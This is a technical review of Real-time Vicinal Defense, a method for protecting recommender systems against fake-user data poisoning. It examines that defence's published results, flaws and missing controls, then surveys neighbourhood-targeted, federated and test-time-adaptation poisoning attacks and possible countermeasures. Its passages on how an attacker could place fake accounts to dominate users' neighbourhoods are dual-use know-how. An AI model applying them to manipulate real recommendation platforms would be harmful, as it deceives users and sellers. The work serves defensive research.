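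The RVD paper cites mixup but not Chapelle and colleagues, Vapnik's chapter on VRM or Bottou and Vapnik's work on local learning. Xu and colleagues mention mixup only to reject it as poorly suited to sparse ratings tables. They may have taken the word "vicinal" from the mixup paper, but they do not explain the name. Results about VRM, including the generalisation bounds of Zhang, Hsieh and Tao, do not apply to RVD.

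## What the tests of Real-time Vicinal Defense found

The two theorems don't predict how far RVD will lower a target item's hit ratio, so the case for it depends on experiments. Xu and colleagues tested RVD on three datasets of film ratings and one of Yelp ratings. In each test, the attacker added about three fake users for every 100 real ones, and no fake user could rate more items than the average user. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

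| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings | Ratings per user | Fake users at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 943 | 1,682 | 100,000 | 106 | 28 |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | 1,000,209 | 166 | 181 |
| FilmTrust | 796 | 2,011 | 30,880 | 39 | 24 |
| Yelp | 14,575 | 25,602 | 555,374 | 38 | 437 |

This is a generous budget. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe even 1% as a considerable expense for a real attacker.

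The experiments covered four recommenders: matrix factorisation, AutoRec, CDAE and NSVD. CDAE is a neural network that learns to restore a user's history from a damaged copy. NSVD is a form of matrix factorisation that builds a user's vector from the items the user has rated.

The tests used seven attacks, each promoting five randomly chosen unpopular items whose target hit ratio was 0 beforehand. Random and Average give the targets top ratings and also rate other items chosen at random. PGA adjusts the ratings of well-liked items step by step to do the most damage. TNA builds on the most influential users in the data. AUSH trains a neural network to produce histories that look real. MixRand blends the histories of two users, and MixInf also estimates which blends will do the most harm.

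### The competing defences

Xu and colleagues compared RVD with three other defences, all on matrix factorisation. One was APR, which trains against worst-case shifts of the embeddings.

Another was Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorisation (LTSMF), which Cheng and Hurley proposed in 2010. It drops a fixed percentage of the ratings, those with the largest squared errors, and fits the model to the rest. To succeed, it has to drop the fake ratings before the model learns them. If the model predicts one star for a film and a fake user gives it five, the squared error is 16 and LTSMF will probably drop the rating. But if the model has learned to predict 4.8, the squared error is 0.04 and the fake rating stays.

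The third was Robust Matrix Factorisation (RMF), from 2017, which solves

$$\min_U\ \|Y - A(UU^\top Y)\|_F^2$$

Y is the table of ratings, and UUᵀ contains a weight for each pair of users. The method predicts a user's ratings as a weighted sum of everyone's ratings. A sets the cells without a rating to zero, and the double bars with the F mean the method adds up the squared errors in the other cells. Squared errors are normally sensitive to outliers, so any robustness probably comes from having one set of vectors to fit instead of two.

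### Results for matrix factorisation

The table gives the target hit ratio in the top 50 without a defence and with RVD.

| Attack | MovieLens 100K, none | MovieLens 100K, RVD | MovieLens 1M, none | MovieLens 1M, RVD | FilmTrust, none | FilmTrust, RVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUSH | 0.994 | 0.069 | 0.999 | 0.011 | 0.864 | 0.362 |
| PGA | 0.994 | 0.032 | 0.928 | 0.004 | 0.542 | 0.128 |
| TNA | 0.995 | 0.012 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.869 | 0.849 |
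| MixInf | 0.998 | 0.294 | 1.000 | 0.564 | 0.886 | 0.873 |
| MixRand | 0.997 | 0.202 | 1.000 | 0.042 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| Random | 0.950 | 0.011 | 0.976 | 0.004 | 0.690 | 0.108 |
| Average | 0.996 | 0.018 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.565 | 0.136 |

On MovieLens 1M, RVD almost eliminated five of the attacks. A hit ratio of 0.002 (0.2%) is below chance, since fifty films picked at random would include a given film 1.3% of the time. But under MixInf, targets still reached 56% of users. On FilmTrust, RVD had almost no effect on TNA, MixInf or MixRand.

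No defence was best on every dataset. On MovieLens 1M, RVD had the lowest hit ratio averaged over the seven attacks, at 0.09, followed by RMF at 0.14. On MovieLens 100K, RMF did better, averaging 0.02 against RVD's 0.09. Under the MixRand attack, for example, the hit ratio was 0.016 with RMF and 0.202 with RVD. On FilmTrust, the average was 0.36 with LTSMF, 0.48 with RVD and 0.80 with RMF, and the RMF result was slightly worse than using no defence.

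Small differences in these figures mean little, because there were only five target items and Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. Many of LTSMF's hit ratios are close to multiples of 0.2, such as 0.400, 0.197, 0.799, 0.200 and 1.000 on MovieLens 1M. A value of 0.2 probably means that one of the five targets reached almost every user and the other four reached none. LTSMF would produce this pattern if it either dropped an item's fake ratings early or never dropped them. Choosing five different items could have changed the results considerably.

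### A duplicated row in the Yelp results

The table leaves out Yelp because the published Yelp figures for matrix factorisation are unreliable. The seven hit ratios with RVD (0.162, 0.148, 0.170, 0.198, 0.170, 0.185 and 0.179) also appear in an appendix, in the same order, as the accuracy of undefended matrix factorisation on MovieLens 100K. One of the two rows is almost certainly a copying error.

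The mistake is more likely to be in the hit ratios. Accuracy usually varies little between attacks, as these numbers do, whereas the hit ratio of CDAE on Yelp with RVD ranges from 0.167 to 0.919. However, the paper's main text also gives the Yelp hit ratios as around 0.17.

The problem affects the one test in which RVD appears to have helped the attacker. Under the Average attack on Yelp, the hit ratio was 0.163 without a defence and 0.179 with RVD. The undefended figure is also strange, since the very similar Random attack reached 0.975. Counting this test for or against RVD would be unwise.

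Xu and colleagues claim that RVD ranks first in over half of all cases. It had the lowest hit ratio in 15 of 28 comparisons with the Yelp figures included, and in 10 of 21 without them.

### Why the undefended hit ratios were so high

In most of these tests, the undefended model recommended the target items to more than half of the users. In the tests of VAT and PamaCF, the same kind of attack on matrix factorisation never reached more than 0.25% of users. Those tests used a 1% budget and other datasets. But Xie and colleagues also used MovieLens 1M, and their undefended model had a top-10 hit ratio of 1.25% under the Rev attack.

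The training loss may explain much of the gap. Suppose an unpopular film has three honest ratings that average three stars, and 181 fake users give it five. Its average is then 4.97, probably higher than that of any widely watched film. A model trained only on recorded ratings, as in the loss that Xu and colleagues print, will tend to rank it near the top of everyone's list. Xie and colleagues used BPR, which trains the model to score the films each user chose above those the user ignored. Nearly all real users ignored this film, so training on their choices repeatedly pushes its score down.

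If so, RVD faced attacks that were unusually effective but also unusually easy to counter, because the model did not account for how few people had watched the film. A test with a BPR recommender would show whether RVD still helps when the model already accounts for this.

When the loss uses only recorded ratings, RVD may also work mainly by raising other films' scores, as the previous section explained. If the films that the neighbours liked fill the top 50, all other films drop off the list, attacked or not.

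### Other recommenders, and the attacks that blend real histories

The next table gives target hit ratios for the other three recommenders, averaged over the seven attacks. Each cell shows the ratio without a defence, then with RVD. The lists have 50 items, except on Yelp, where they have 500.

| Recommender | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens 1M | FilmTrust | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRec | 0.89 → 0.04 | 0.57 → 0.01 | 0.57 → 0.08 | 1.00 → 0.001 |
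| CDAE | 0.67 → 0.06 | 1.00 → 0.03 | 0.53 → 0.14 | 1.00 → 0.47 |
| NSVD | 0.89 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.09 | 0.32 → 0.07 | 0.65 → 0.24 |

RVD lowered the hit ratio in all 84 tests behind these averages, which is the best evidence for it. Xu and colleagues say that the two neural networks, AutoRec and CDAE, are generally easier to defend, possibly because they represent users better. This held for the MixInf attack on MovieLens 1M, where the hit ratio with RVD was 0.016 for AutoRec, 0.128 for CDAE, 0.252 for NSVD and 0.564 for matrix factorisation. But under the same attack on Yelp, the hit ratio was 0.919 for CDAE and 0.253 for NSVD. On MovieLens 100K, NSVD did better than both networks.

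The type of attack is a better guide to where RVD fails. Excluding matrix factorisation on Yelp, MixInf or MixRand had the highest hit ratio with RVD in 13 of the remaining 15 combinations of dataset and recommender. In the other two, RVD reduced the hit ratios of all seven attacks to similarly low levels.

Because both attacks blend real histories, their fakes are likely to turn up in neighbourhoods. Wu and Lian, two of the three RVD researchers, had helped design both attacks, and they deserve credit for including attacks that expose their defence's weakness. In their tests of VAT, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that defences that only try to remove noise worked mostly against random attacks and could make other attacks more successful. An average over seven attacks therefore depends a lot on how many of them are simple.

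### Accuracy under attack

The table gives accuracy on users' hidden test items under the AUSH attack, before and after adding RVD.

| Recommender | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens 1M | FilmTrust | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRec | 0.224 → 0.343 | 0.058 → 0.121 | 0.846 → 0.854 | 0.208 → 0.232 |
| CDAE | 0.171 → 0.219 | 0.056 → 0.064 | 0.854 → 0.850 | 0.211 → 0.200 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.162 → 0.204 | 0.072 → 0.088 | 0.866 → 0.828 | 0.314 → 0.325 |
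| NSVD | 0.292 → 0.401 | 0.154 → 0.138 | 0.866 → 0.834 | 0.405 → 0.390 |

The first figure for matrix factorisation on MovieLens 100K comes from the duplicated row and may be wrong. Accuracy rose in ten of the 16 cells and fell in six. The abstract's claim that RVD works "without sacrificing accuracy" is too strong, although most of the losses are small. NSVD lost accuracy under all seven attacks on FilmTrust, and under six of the seven on both MovieLens 1M and Yelp. Its worst loss, almost a fifth, was under the Random attack on MovieLens 1M, where accuracy fell from 0.171 to 0.138.

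The results for NSVD also show that the choice of recommender can matter as much as the defence. On MovieLens 1M, NSVD without RVD was more accurate than any of the other three recommenders with RVD. Five of the seven attacks had hit ratios below 0.1 against undefended NSVD, but it was still vulnerable to MixInf and MixRand, which reached 0.836 and 0.898.

Xu and colleagues suggest that RVD improves accuracy by repairing damage from the attack or by adapting the model better to the current user. Removing the targets makes room in the list, but that cannot be the main reason for the gains. Under PGA on MovieLens 1M, AutoRec's undefended hit ratio was 0.152, so with five targets the average list contained 0.76 of them. RVD freed less than one place in 50, yet accuracy rose from 0.043 to 0.115. The attack may have harmed the model in other ways, or AutoRec may fit users poorly until it gets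 extra training on their own data, in which case the gain has nothing to do with security.

### Time per user

Xu and colleagues measured the time needed to serve one user on Yelp, their largest dataset.

| Recommender | Without RVD (seconds) | With RVD (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRec | 0.007 | 0.131 |
| CDAE | 0.162 | 1.268 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.007 | 0.056 |
| NSVD | 0.169 | 0.595 |

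They call the delay negligible for a single user. That is fair for matrix factorisation, but users would notice CDAE's wait of more than a second on a website. The total workload is a bigger problem. At these speeds, serving a million people once on the same machine would take about 16 hours instead of 2 hours with matrix factorisation, and about 15 days instead of 2 days with CDAE.

These estimates are optimistic, because the neighbour search also gets slower as the number of users grows. With a million users, each search would compute about 69 times as many distances as in the Yelp test. Xu and colleagues propose storing each user's neighbours and updating them only occasionally, since embeddings change slowly. This would avoid most of the searching but would not reduce the fine-tuning. They also suggest a K-D tree, an index that divides the space one coordinate at a time, but such trees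 lose most of their advantage when embeddings have dozens of dimensions.

### Adding RVD to other defences

Because RVD runs after training, an operator can add it to a model that already has another defence. Xu and colleagues added it to LTSMF and RMF, and report that it lowered the average hit ratio in most LTSMF tests and every RMF test. In their one numerical example, the AUSH attack on MovieLens 100K, the hit ratio was 0.025 with RMF alone and 0 with RVD added. The other results are in charts without exact figures.

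The gain in this example starts from a low level, since 0.025 is about 24 of the 943 users for each target. Combining RMF with RVD would be more valuable on FilmTrust, where RMF alone failed badly. Xu and colleagues say the combination doesn't reduce accuracy "too much", so there was apparently some loss.

### How large a neighbourhood was

For each combination of dataset and recommender, Xu and colleagues used the same value of k, the number of neighbours, for all seven attacks.

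| Dataset | AutoRec | CDAE | Matrix factorisation | NSVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 12 | 12 | 12 | 25 |
| MovieLens 1M | 12 | 12 | 12 | 70 |
| FilmTrust | 12 | 12 | 650 | 7 |
| Yelp | 100 | 200 | 100 | 900 |

FilmTrust has 796 real users and 24 fake ones, so a neighbourhood of 650 contains about 79% of all accounts and is hardly local. If the fakes were evenly spread, each user's neighbourhood would include about 19 of them, and fine-tuning would amount to more training on nearly the same poisoned data. That fits the results for TNA, MixInf and MixRand, which barely changed.

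Yet the same setting cut the hit ratio from 0.690 to 0.108 under the Random attack. Fake users with random histories may not resemble any other users. If so, most of them would be among the about 170 accounts that the neighbourhood leaves out, and RVD would be working as an outlier filter, the kind of defence its designers meant to improve on.

Xu and colleagues do not explain how they chose k. They assume the defender doesn't know the attack or the target items, so the defender could not pick the value that gives the lowest target hit ratio. If the researchers chose k by looking at the test results, the reported hit ratios are better than an operator could expect. They say performance is fairly stable as long as k is not extremely large or small. But they chose 7 for one recommender and 650 for another on the same dataset, so an operator has little idea what counts as extreme.

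### Missing controls

Xu and colleagues give no results for RVD on unpoisoned data. Testing this would separate their two explanations for the gains in accuracy. If AutoRec's accuracy on MovieLens 1M also doubled without an attack, the cause would be better personalisation. If it stayed the same or fell, the gain under attack would mostly come from repairing damage from the attack. For NSVD, the test would show whether RVD also lowers accuracy without an attack.

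Another useful control would replace the neighbours with randomly chosen users. With k = 12, the set contains the user's own history and 11 others. If about 3% of all accounts are fake, 11 randomly chosen accounts include no fakes 72% of the time. Training on twelve mostly honest histories might be enough to push an unpopular item off the list, even if the users are not similar. If random users worked as well as neighbours, similarity between users would not contribute to the defence, and the operator could skip the neighbour search. A version with k = 1 would show how much of the effect comes from training on the user's own history alone.

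Neither control would show whether RVD suppresses unpopular items in general. On MovieLens 1M, 12 users with an average number of ratings would together have rated only 1,987 of the 3,706 films, even if no two had rated the same film. On Yelp, 100 such users would leave at least 85% of the items unrated. If fine-tuning favours the items that neighbours have rated, it will lower the ranking of most of the catalogue, including the targets. Recommending the 50 most-rated films to everyone would also give a target hit ratio of about zero on MovieLens 1M, since 181 fake ratings are fewer than the 270 ratings an average film has.

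This might not show up in the accuracy figures. The hidden test items come from users' own ratings, so most of them are likely to be popular. On FilmTrust, lists of only 50 recommendations included the hidden film for about 85% of users, which suggests that the ratings there concentrate on a small number of films. Researchers could check by picking honest items with as few genuine ratings as the targets and counting how often they are recommended before and after RVD. If these items also disappeared, RVD would be protecting users from fake promotion while harming small sellers and users with unusual tastes.

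The researchers also left out a simpler measurement. They knew which accounts were fake, so they could have counted the fakes in each real user's neighbourhood and compared the hit ratio for users with none, one or several. This would test their central assumption, that fakes are rarer among neighbours than in the dataset as a whole. It would also show whether MixInf succeeds because its fakes get into neighbourhoods or because fine-tuning fails to undo the original training.

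None of the seven attacks was designed with RVD in mind. An attacker who knew about it could try to place fakes among the nearest neighbours of many real users, instead of just promoting the target in the pooled model. Wang (2024) points out that recommenders based on similarity between users are vulnerable to fake profiles that manipulate neighbourhoods. A fair adaptive test would give the attacker the value of k and the fine-tuning procedure, keep the budget at 3%, and let the attacker optimise the hit ratio after fine-tuning. A hit ratio that stayed near 0.002 would rule out the possibility that RVD succeeded only because the original attacks did not aim fakes at real users' neighbourhoods.

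### Replication and later comparisons

No one appears to have independently replicated these results. The dblp computer science bibliography lists the paper by Xu and colleagues only as a 2023 preprint. The June 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues covers 46 papers on defences, including preprints, but not the RVD paper, even though that paper's title fits the survey's search terms.

*Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) proposes another defence, which trains three recommendation models together to make them more robust. The published hit ratios for RVD and VAT don't show which works better, because the tests used different attack budgets and mostly different data, and the undefended models differed greatly in how easily they could be poisoned. A direct comparison would need to run both defences on the same poisoned models, with the same target items and list lengths.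 Wang and colleagues describe the lack of standard benchmarks as a problem for the whole field.

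## Attacks aimed at a neighbourhood

RVD works only if nearly all of a user's neighbours are honest. Xu and colleagues expect this because fake users are rare. On MovieLens 1M, the attacks added 181 fakes to 6,040 real users, so 2.9% of all accounts were fake. If fakes mixed evenly with everyone else, a set of 12 neighbours would contain 0.35 fakes on average, and at least one about 30% of the time. (If the user's own history takes one of the 12 places, the figures are 0.32 and 28%.) With the same share of fakes and k = 100, about 95% of neighbourhoods would contain at least one.

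The RVD results on this dataset are hard to explain if fake users were evenly mixed with real ones. Even mixing would have given 30% of users a fake neighbour. After RVD, the TNA attack's targets reached only 0.2% of matrix factorisation's users, so one fake among 12 neighbours would almost never have been enough for the attack to succeed. But MixInf's targets still reached 56% of users, nearly twice the share that would have had a fake neighbour. Either MixInf's fakes were much more common in neighbourhoods than in the dataset, or fine-tuning often failed to undo the original training even when every neighbour was honest.

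An attacker has no reason to spread fake accounts evenly. Seven fake accounts placed close to one user would be a majority of that user's 12 neighbours, although they are only about 0.1% of the user base. If the fakes were spread evenly, the chance of such a neighbourhood would be less than 1 in 80 million.

Fake users don't always need to be a majority of a neighbourhood to change its predictions, because fine-tuning doesn't work by majority vote. Suppose that all 12 neighbours have the same embedding, each fake gives the target item five stars, and no honest neighbour has rated it. If the model counts unrated items as zeros, the predicted rating after complete fine-tuning is 0.4 with one fake and 2.9 with seven. If training uses only known ratings, one fake is enough for a prediction of 5, because its rating is the only one for that item in the neighbourhood.

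### What limits the attacker

The most obvious limit is the number of fake accounts. If each group of seven fakes surrounded one real user, 181 fakes would cover only 25 users. To put seven fakes in every real user's neighbourhood, each fake would have to appear in about 234 neighbourhoods, whereas an average account appears in 12, including its own. Putting just one fake in each neighbourhood would still require every fake to appear in 33.

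How easily fake users can enter their victims' neighbourhoods depends on how similar the victims' tastes are. When hundreds of users have similar tastes, one fake can be close to all of them, but it must compete with many real users for the same 12 neighbour places. There is less competition when tastes differ widely, but each fake can reach fewer victims. A seller with a narrow audience has an easier task than one who wants to reach everybody.

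The attacker also needs to know what the victims like. On a site that publishes ratings, anyone can collect them and train a substitute model to estimate which users are close to each other. If histories are private, the attacker can still imitate a type of customer, but will find it harder to get close to a particular person.

### Fakes that compete to be neighbours

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, attacked a recommender that has no trained parameters. It scores an item for a user by summing the ratings from the user's 30 nearest neighbours, weighted by similarity. Their attack, UNAttack, aims to get fake users into real users' neighbourhoods and the target item into the real users' recommendations. The attacker knows all the ratings and how the recommender works, and gives each fake user about as many ratings as an average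 user has.

The table shows the target hit ratio in the top 20, as a percentage, for target items with fewer than five honest ratings. The number of fake users is given as a percentage of the number of real users.

| Dataset | No attack | Random attack, 2% fakes | UNAttack, 0.5% fakes | UNAttack, 1% fakes | UNAttack, 2% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 0.01 | 0.42 | 5.33 | 8.27 | 11.42 |
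| MovieLens 100K | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 6.75 |
| Amazon video | 0.04 | 3.90 | 9.26 | 12.09 | 15.72 |

On MovieLens 100K, about 19 fake profiles with random histories had no effect, while the same number of well-placed fakes reached about 64 of the 943 users. Half as many well-placed fakes reached only about four. MovieLens users have rated 106 films on average, so popular films get support from many neighbours, and a target probably needs several fakes in the same neighbourhood to compete. In the Amazon data, where users have only ten ratings on average, 12 fakes reached about 220 users.

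A larger neighbourhood was not reliably safer. As Chen and colleagues increased the number of neighbours from 1 to 50, the hit ratio rose on FilmTrust and Amazon, but on MovieLens it fell once the number passed 30. The extra neighbours may have lowered it by adding support for other films. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra honest users pushed the fakes out, which is less likely because enlarging a neighbourhood can't remove anyone from it.

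All the attacks did worse when the recommender used Euclidean (straight-line) distance than when it used cosine or Pearson similarity. Cosine and Pearson similarity depend on the direction of users' rating vectors and ignore their length. For example, a real user at (1, 2) and a fake user at (3, 6) have a cosine similarity of 1, but they are 4.5 units apart. A second real user at (2, 1) has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the first, but is 1.4 units away. Chen and colleagues found it easier to match the direction of real users' vectors than to get close to them.

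This is mildly encouraging for RVD, which also uses Euclidean distance. But Chen and colleagues measured distances between raw rating vectors, whereas RVD measures them between embeddings from a model trained on the fakes. AutoRec and NSVD compute each user's embedding from their history, so a fake whose history closely matches a real user's will have nearly the same embedding, in length as well as direction. Chen and colleagues also explain how to design fakes for cosine similarity only, and fakes designed for Euclidean distance might do better.

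They also don't report how accurate the recommender was with each measure. If empty cells count as zeros, Euclidean distance in a sparse table favours users with short histories, who may not help much to predict anyone's tastes. Some of the resistance could therefore come with worse recommendations.

The same fakes also worked against recommenders that train one model on everybody's data. With 1% fakes and randomly chosen targets on the Amazon data, the hit ratio was 13.0% for the neighbour-based recommender and 36.5% for matrix factorisation with the BPR loss. On MovieLens 100K, the figures were 2.0% and 1.6%. The difference between the datasets makes sense, since the attack gives each target about 24 fake ratings on Amazon, where an average item has nine ratings, but only nine on MovieLens, where an average film has 59.

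This is a problem for RVD, because the same accounts could poison both the original training and the fine-tuning. The seven attacks in the RVD tests did not include UNAttack, and none of them was adapted to the defence.

### Neighbours that exchange model updates

In a decentralised recommender, users' histories stay on their own devices. Each device trains its own model and exchanges model updates with the devices of similar users selected by a server. In *Poisoning Decentralized Collaborative Recommender System and Its Countermeasures*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave each device 50 neighbours and put 1% of the devices under the control of an attacker who wanted to promote unpopular items. The attacker saw only the updates that honest neighbours sent, but could send back any updates, adapted to each malicious device's neighbours.

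The target hit ratio in the top 20 rose from 0 to 86% on MovieLens 1M and 92% on Amazon music data, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The best of three competing attacks, which used the same strategy for all its devices, reached 15% on MovieLens and 3% on Amazon.

If malicious devices were evenly mixed with the rest, only about 40% of users would have one among their 50 neighbours, but the attack reached more than twice as many. The malicious devices may have appeared in more neighbourhoods than average, and the server also reassigned neighbours during training, which could have exposed more users to them. Spreading the malicious devices across neighbourhoods seems to have mattered, because the attack was weaker when Zheng and colleagues removed the part that makes these devices differ from each other. The attack also achieved little when only 0.2% of devices were malicious.

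A fake customer in a shop has much less power than a malicious device, because it can only leave false ratings, which the shop's software turns into changes to the model, while the device can send exaggerated changes directly. Zheng and colleagues also assume that the attacker takes over devices after the server has first assigned neighbours, so the attacker starts with places in real neighbourhoods and doesn't have to work to get them. The 86% is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to RVD. The benefit of fitting each fake to its own neighbours is more likely to carry over, since an attacker can tailor a shop's fake customers in the same way.

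### Promotion to a chosen group

*Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) targets a subgroup of a federated recommender's users, such as older people who might buy health supplements. In a federated recommender, devices keep their own data and send model updates to a central server, which combines them into one shared model. The attacker controls 0.1% or 0.2% of the devices and sees only the shared model. They try to promote target items to people who have already chosen certain related items, while affecting everyone else as little as possible.

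On all three datasets, the targets reached the top five recommendations of everyone in the chosen group and of between 3.8% and 6.3% of users outside it. The separation was weaker in the top ten, which the targets reached for 12% of outside users on MovieLens 1M, 38% on MovieLens 100K and 58% on Steam, a dataset of computer games.

The chosen groups seem to have been very small. In the main comparison on Steam, the group's hit ratios are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests it had 61 of the 3,753 users. The attacker had seven or eight devices. An operator who checked only the average top-five hit ratio on Steam would have seen about 8%, with no sign that one group was getting the targets every time.

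These recommenders don't select neighbours, and the attackers again sent model updates directly, so the percentages provide little evidence about RVD. But the result shows that attackers can single out victims by their similar tastes alone, even through a model that everyone shares. RVD fine-tunes on users with similar embeddings, so an attacker who can imitate a group's tastes could try to fill that group's neighbourhoods. A test of RVD should therefore report hit ratios for separate groups of users as well as the average.

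### Poisoning models that adapt during use

Local training resembles test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model keeps adjusting its weights to the inputs it receives. These inputs have no labels, so the model usually learns from its own predictions. Two 2023 studies found that an attacker could make such a model less accurate for other users by submitting doctored inputs.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that those tests gave the attacker too much access. In the first attack, DIA, the attacker could see the model's current weights and other users' inputs, and in the second, TePA, all the poisoned inputs arrived before normal adaptation began. Su and colleagues let the attacker see only the original model and the answers to the attacker's own inputs, and they mixed those inputs with honest ones. They modified the older attacks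 to fit these rules and designed two new attacks.

The table gives the model's error rate on honest users' images from CIFAR10-C, a set of distorted CIFAR-10 images. Without adaptation, the error rate was 43.8%.

| Adaptation method | No attack | DIA | TePA | Stronger of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
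| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than researchers had believed. Their tests support this for CoTTA and ROID, whose error rates rose by less than three points, but not for TENT, which learns from every input. TENT's error rate was 73.9%, much higher than with no adaptation.

They then added protections one at a time to a simple method like TENT. Ignoring inputs on which the model was uncertain reduced the error rate under the more damaging of the two new attacks from 73.9% to 46.2%. Adding training on altered copies of the inputs reduced it to 24.0%, and also averaging the weights over time reduced it to 20.2%. One of the two attacks used poisons on which the model was confident, to get past the first protection, so this was a harder test than most defences face.

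*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to federated systems whose devices adapt during use and send the results to a server. The attacker, who controls one device in the basic setup, sees only the shared model and wants to make it less accurate for everyone else. Iftee and colleagues report substantial damage on distorted images.

In both kinds of system, the harm spreads because changes to the weights persist, so one person's inputs later affect other people. RVD avoids this by restoring the saved weights each time, as does Hardt and Sun's method for language models. An operator would lose that protection by keeping the fine-tuned weights, or by letting users' devices send them back to be combined. However, restoring the weights doesn't remove false records from the stored data, and RVD will retrieve those records again whenever they are among a user's neighbours.

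The protections don't fully transfer either. A fake five-star rating has a definite label, so a check for uncertain predictions may not catch it. Smaller or averaged training steps would limit a fake neighbour's influence during fine-tuning, but they would also limit how much of the original poisoning the honest neighbours can undo.

### Measuring distance with a separate encoder

RVD finds neighbours with the same model that the attacker may have poisoned. A platform could instead use a separate encoder, a model that turns a user's history into an embedding, that has never trained on the suspect records. False ratings then could not shift honest users' embeddings.

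Jia and colleagues' vote certificates and Peri and colleagues' neighbour filter both relied on image features that the poison could not affect. Neither result shows how well a separately trained encoder would protect a recommender, and there may be no clean interaction data to train that encoder on.

An encoder cannot distinguish a copied history from a real one, so a good encoder will place a fake user right next to the person whose tastes the fake imitates. It would be more useful if it relied on records that are expensive to falsify, such as paid purchases.

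### Limiting each neighbour's influence

A cap on each neighbour's influence can stop one extreme neighbour from outweighing the rest. Suppose each honest neighbour lowers the target item's predicted rating by 0.05 and each fake raises it by 2. With 11 honest neighbours and one fake, the rating rises by 1.45. If each neighbour's effect is capped at 0.1, the rating falls by 0.45 instead. But with seven fakes and five honest neighbours, it rises by 0.45 even with the cap.

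Zheng and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, called UCSU, against their own attack on decentralised recommenders. Each device scales unusually large updates down to the average size, stores the updates it receives, and applies only the largest tenth. They report that on MovieLens 1M this countered the attack with a negligible loss of accuracy, though they give the results only in a chart. Scaling alone was less effective, and they acknowledge that an attacker can get around it by adding more malicious neighbours.

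Preferring the largest updates is an odd choice for a defence against exaggeration. Zheng and colleagues argue that poisoned updates are small at first, so honest updates dilute them before they grow. They report no test against an attacker who knows about UCSU, although such knowledge can matter a great deal, as it did in the tests of mixup.

Individual devices also have trouble judging their neighbours. According to *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026), a central server can compare everyone's updates and discard outliers, while a device in a decentralised system sees only a small, changing selection of them. The paper describes protection against poisoning as an open problem when devices exchange updates at irregular times. RVD has an advantage here because a platform that runs it centrally can inspect all the accounts.

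Taking the median of the updates is stricter than capping them. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it reduced the attack's effect but made recommendations significantly worse. Yan and colleagues found that it weakened their attack on the two MovieLens datasets when very few devices were malicious, but it noticeably reduced accuracy. The median stopped working once 1% of devices were malicious. Some other defences, including one called Bulyan, strengthened the attack.

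Sparse data may explain the loss of accuracy. If 12 neighbours each propose a change to a film's score, and those who haven't rated the film propose zero, the median is zero unless at least half of them have rated it. On MovieLens 1M, the average film has ratings from 4.5% of users. A median would therefore stop a fake neighbour from changing its target's score, but it would also block changes to most films that only a few honest neighbours have rated.

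A platform running RVD could also limit how many neighbourhoods an account may appear in. With a limit of 50, 181 fakes could fill at most 9,050 places. That is enough to take 7 of the 12 places, a majority, in the neighbourhoods of about 1,290 real users, or 21% of them. The limit would also keep some honest users with typical tastes out of neighbourhoods where they would be useful. UCSU restricts the size of updates but not the number of users they reach.

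### Checking accounts

Phone verification, a minimum number of paid purchases or a waiting period for new accounts would make each fake account slower or more expensive to set up. The experiments on UNAttack, decentralised recommenders and Spattack did not include such checks, but they did vary the number of fake accounts or malicious devices, which the checks are meant to reduce. On MovieLens 100K, halving the number of fake accounts cut the number of users UNAttack reached from about 64 to about four. Checks on new accounts would not stop an attacker who takes over existing ones, which is the kind of attacker Zheng and colleagues assume.

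They would also be less effective against an attacker who targets only a few users. Spattack needed at most eight devices to reach everyone in its chosen group on Steam, and seven fake accounts can form a majority of one person's 12 neighbours. A platform could make mass promotion too expensive and still leave individual users and small groups exposed.
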